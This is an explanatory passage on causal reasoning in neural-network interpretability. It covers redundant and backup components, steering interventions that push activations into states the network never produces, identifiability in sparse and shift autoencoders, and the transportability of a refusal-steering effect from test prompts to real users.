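In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares the first chatbot's situation to a well-known puzzle in philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

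The same thing can happen when a neuron's output levels off. If two neurons each send a value of 1 to a third, and the third cannot go above 1, removing either of the two changes nothing. A search that removes one neuron at a time will therefore miss both. They can be found by starting from an input where both output 0 and setting one of them to 1, which changes the third neuron's output.

In another version of the puzzle, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through empty air. GPT-2's backup attention heads in the gift task are like Billy's rock, since they copy the name only if the usual heads fail. Researchers can look for backups by disabling the components they have found and searching again. Finding causes that act at the same moment is harder because researchers don't know which components to disable together. A thousand components form almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.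 Mueller suggests building up sets one component at a time and using more varied text. Varied text could help distinguish, for example, a neuron for geographical terms from one for political terms, which may have the same effect on country names in news reports but different effects elsewhere.

It is unclear how often this matters. Mueller acknowledged that researchers had found backups in large language models but had not yet shown a case of simultaneous redundant causes. Effects in a network usually add up, so removing one component tends to have some detectable effect. But backups alone can make predictions about unfamiliar text wrong. A component that is idle on every tested prompt may take over on a new one, and a researcher who monitors only the usual route would miss it.

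Another problem is that an effect may not depend on every earlier cause in the chain that led to it. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes her duck, and ducking saves her life. Her survival did not depend on the boulder, because she would have lived without it. Many methods for finding circuits keep only the components that affect the final output, so they may leave out steps that explain how a later component works.

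Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, which continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found an internal feature that promotes the next item, but not what activates it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the output. This revealed a chain from detectors for particular numbers, through detectors for sequences of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences. The feature responds mainly to numbers, which the original circuit did not show and which matters for predicting how the model would handle a list of months, for example. Keeping every such step would make a circuit unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping the ones that matter across varied text.

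### Activations the network never produces

Both kinds of experiment can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. For example, in the made-up network that reported whether a switch was on, one activation was zero for every input and became nonzero only after a swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often this happens and when it matters.

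A network's two activations might always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). If a researcher combines the first activation from the point (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

A second example shows the harm this can do. A small network has four activations, h₁ to h₄, from which it computes three units, replacing any negative value with zero:

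- u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
- u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). In all four cases u₃ is zero, so the network recognises class A through u₁ or u₂.

A researcher builds a steering vector by subtracting the average for B from the average for A, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A. But u₁ and u₂ are zero and u₃ is 0.5, so the steering worked through u₃, which plays no part in how the network normally recognises A.

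Such a change can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third possible answer, C, and a value that represents the context. When the context value is between 0.75 and 1, the steered network answers C, which an unsteered network never would. A test that used only lower context values would not reveal this.

One check is to move the altered activations to the nearest point between natural class A activations and see whether the effect remains. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so the answer goes back to B. The check correctly detects the steering, but it isn't fully reliable, because the network never produces that midpoint either, and an average of two class A activations should arguably count as A.

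Unnatural activations are common in practice. Grant and colleagues tested three popular methods, including the version of distributed alignment search used in the price-range experiment, and all three moved activations further from the natural ones than chance variation would. At least for claims about the network's output, this is harmless if the part that moved does not affect later layers. Researchers often cannot tell whether it does, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the activations moved and repeating the intervention in other contexts.

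They also added a penalty to the alignment search to keep altered activations close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In the price-range experiment, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, they searched for directions on some classes and tested them on others. Larger distances during the search went with lower accuracy on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This suggests that staying close to natural activations helps an alignment map generalise, though the task had only two variables and a smaller distance does not guarantee that normally inactive hidden units stay inactive.

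### What the data can separate

All these tests start from a variable that someone has proposed. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover the variables from data. They usually assume that some latent variables c produced the observations x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(c), and look for conditions under which the data determine c, typically up to the order and scale of the variables.

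Without such conditions the task is impossible. If texts vary in sentiment s and topic t, a program could store s and t as two numbers, or s + t and s − t. It can reconstruct the texts equally well from either pair, so low reconstruction error cannot show which pair is right. Sparse autoencoders, which are widely used, have the same problem. They rewrite activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and researchers then look for a meaning for each number. Preferring lists with many zeros rules out some choices but does not in general leave only one.

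Pairs of texts can help distinguish the two ways of storing texts. If two texts differ only in sentiment, one number differs between them under the first way, and both numbers differ under the second. Joshi and colleagues use this idea in a method called sparse shift autoencoders. They prove that, if the pairs vary enough, the method recovers the concepts that differ between texts, up to order and scale.

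The proof does not cover concepts that always change together. If every positive text in a collection is a film review and every negative one is a restaurant review, the same direction fits both sentiment and topic. Adding negative film reviews would separate the two, but adding more texts of the original kinds would not. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

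Researchers can therefore use the assumptions to decide what data to collect. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) apply a related idea in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*. They split data into statistically independent components to detect badly defined variables before these lead to false causal conclusions. Some purposes also don't require recovering the causal variables fully. Steering may require only a subspace that contains the concept, but changing one stored fact requires separating it from its neighbours.

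Even if a method recovers the latent variables perfectly, only an intervention can show that the network uses them. The proofs also assume that the latent variables exist and that the data vary in the required way. Nobody can fully check either assumption for the text used to train a large language model.

### Carrying an effect to new conditions

A variable can be well defined, and the network can use it, and an intervention on it may still have a different effect elsewhere. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which gives conditions for applying a causal effect measured in one setting to another. In a simple case, the settings differ only in how common each kind of case z is, and the effect in the new setting is

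Σ (effect for cases of kind z) × P*(z)

where P*(z) is the share of kind z in the new setting.

Suppose a steering vector raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on short prompts and by 10 on long ones. If 80% of the test prompts are short, the average effect is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 points. If only 30% of real users' prompts are short, we should expect 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 points. The effect at each length is the same, so the developers could have predicted the drop from the test results and the users' prompt lengths.

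The prediction assumes that length is the only relevant difference. If users also write in another language, and the network handles that language with different components, the effects of 40 and 10 may no longer apply. To use the theory, researchers have to specify which mechanisms differ between the two settings, which again requires variables. Joshi and colleagues think the theory could explain why some edits to facts in a network fail, but they leave open whether it can predict, before an edit, which prompts the edit will affect. Interpretability researchers have so far made little use of the theory.

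### Symmetry and pragmatism

Joshi and colleagues discuss two rival views of what an explanation of a network should achieve. Pietro Barbiero and others proposed in 2026 to define interpretability by symmetries, which are changes that should leave an explanation's meaning intact. For example, exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't affect what the network does. Under this definition, an explanation should therefore not depend on a neuron's position in the layer.

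This fits the demand to name the alternatives that the evidence cannot separate, because exchanging the neurons produces one such alternative. Joshi and colleagues object that the account does not yet explain how breaking a symmetry leads to a practical failure. They also worry that if symmetries were chosen to suit human readers, researchers would overlook anything in the network that breaks those symmetries.

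The pragmatic view, which Neel Nanda and others defended in 2025, is a more direct challenge. It holds that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge methods by success on those tasks. On this view, if a steering vector makes a chatbot safer, it doesn't matter whether the vector corresponds to a causal variable.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. On the price questions, for example, the ordinary probe was the better predictor of correct answers until the currency sign changed. A pragmatist could answer that this only shows the need for a better stand-in task that includes unfamiliar currencies. That is a good answer for any change researchers think of testing, and a practical test of this kind exposed the probe's weakness. For changes nobody has thought of, stated assumptions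 might help researchers predict where a method will fail. Joshi and colleagues say their framework allows such predictions for some shifts, but they have not yet tested it by predicting failures before they occur.
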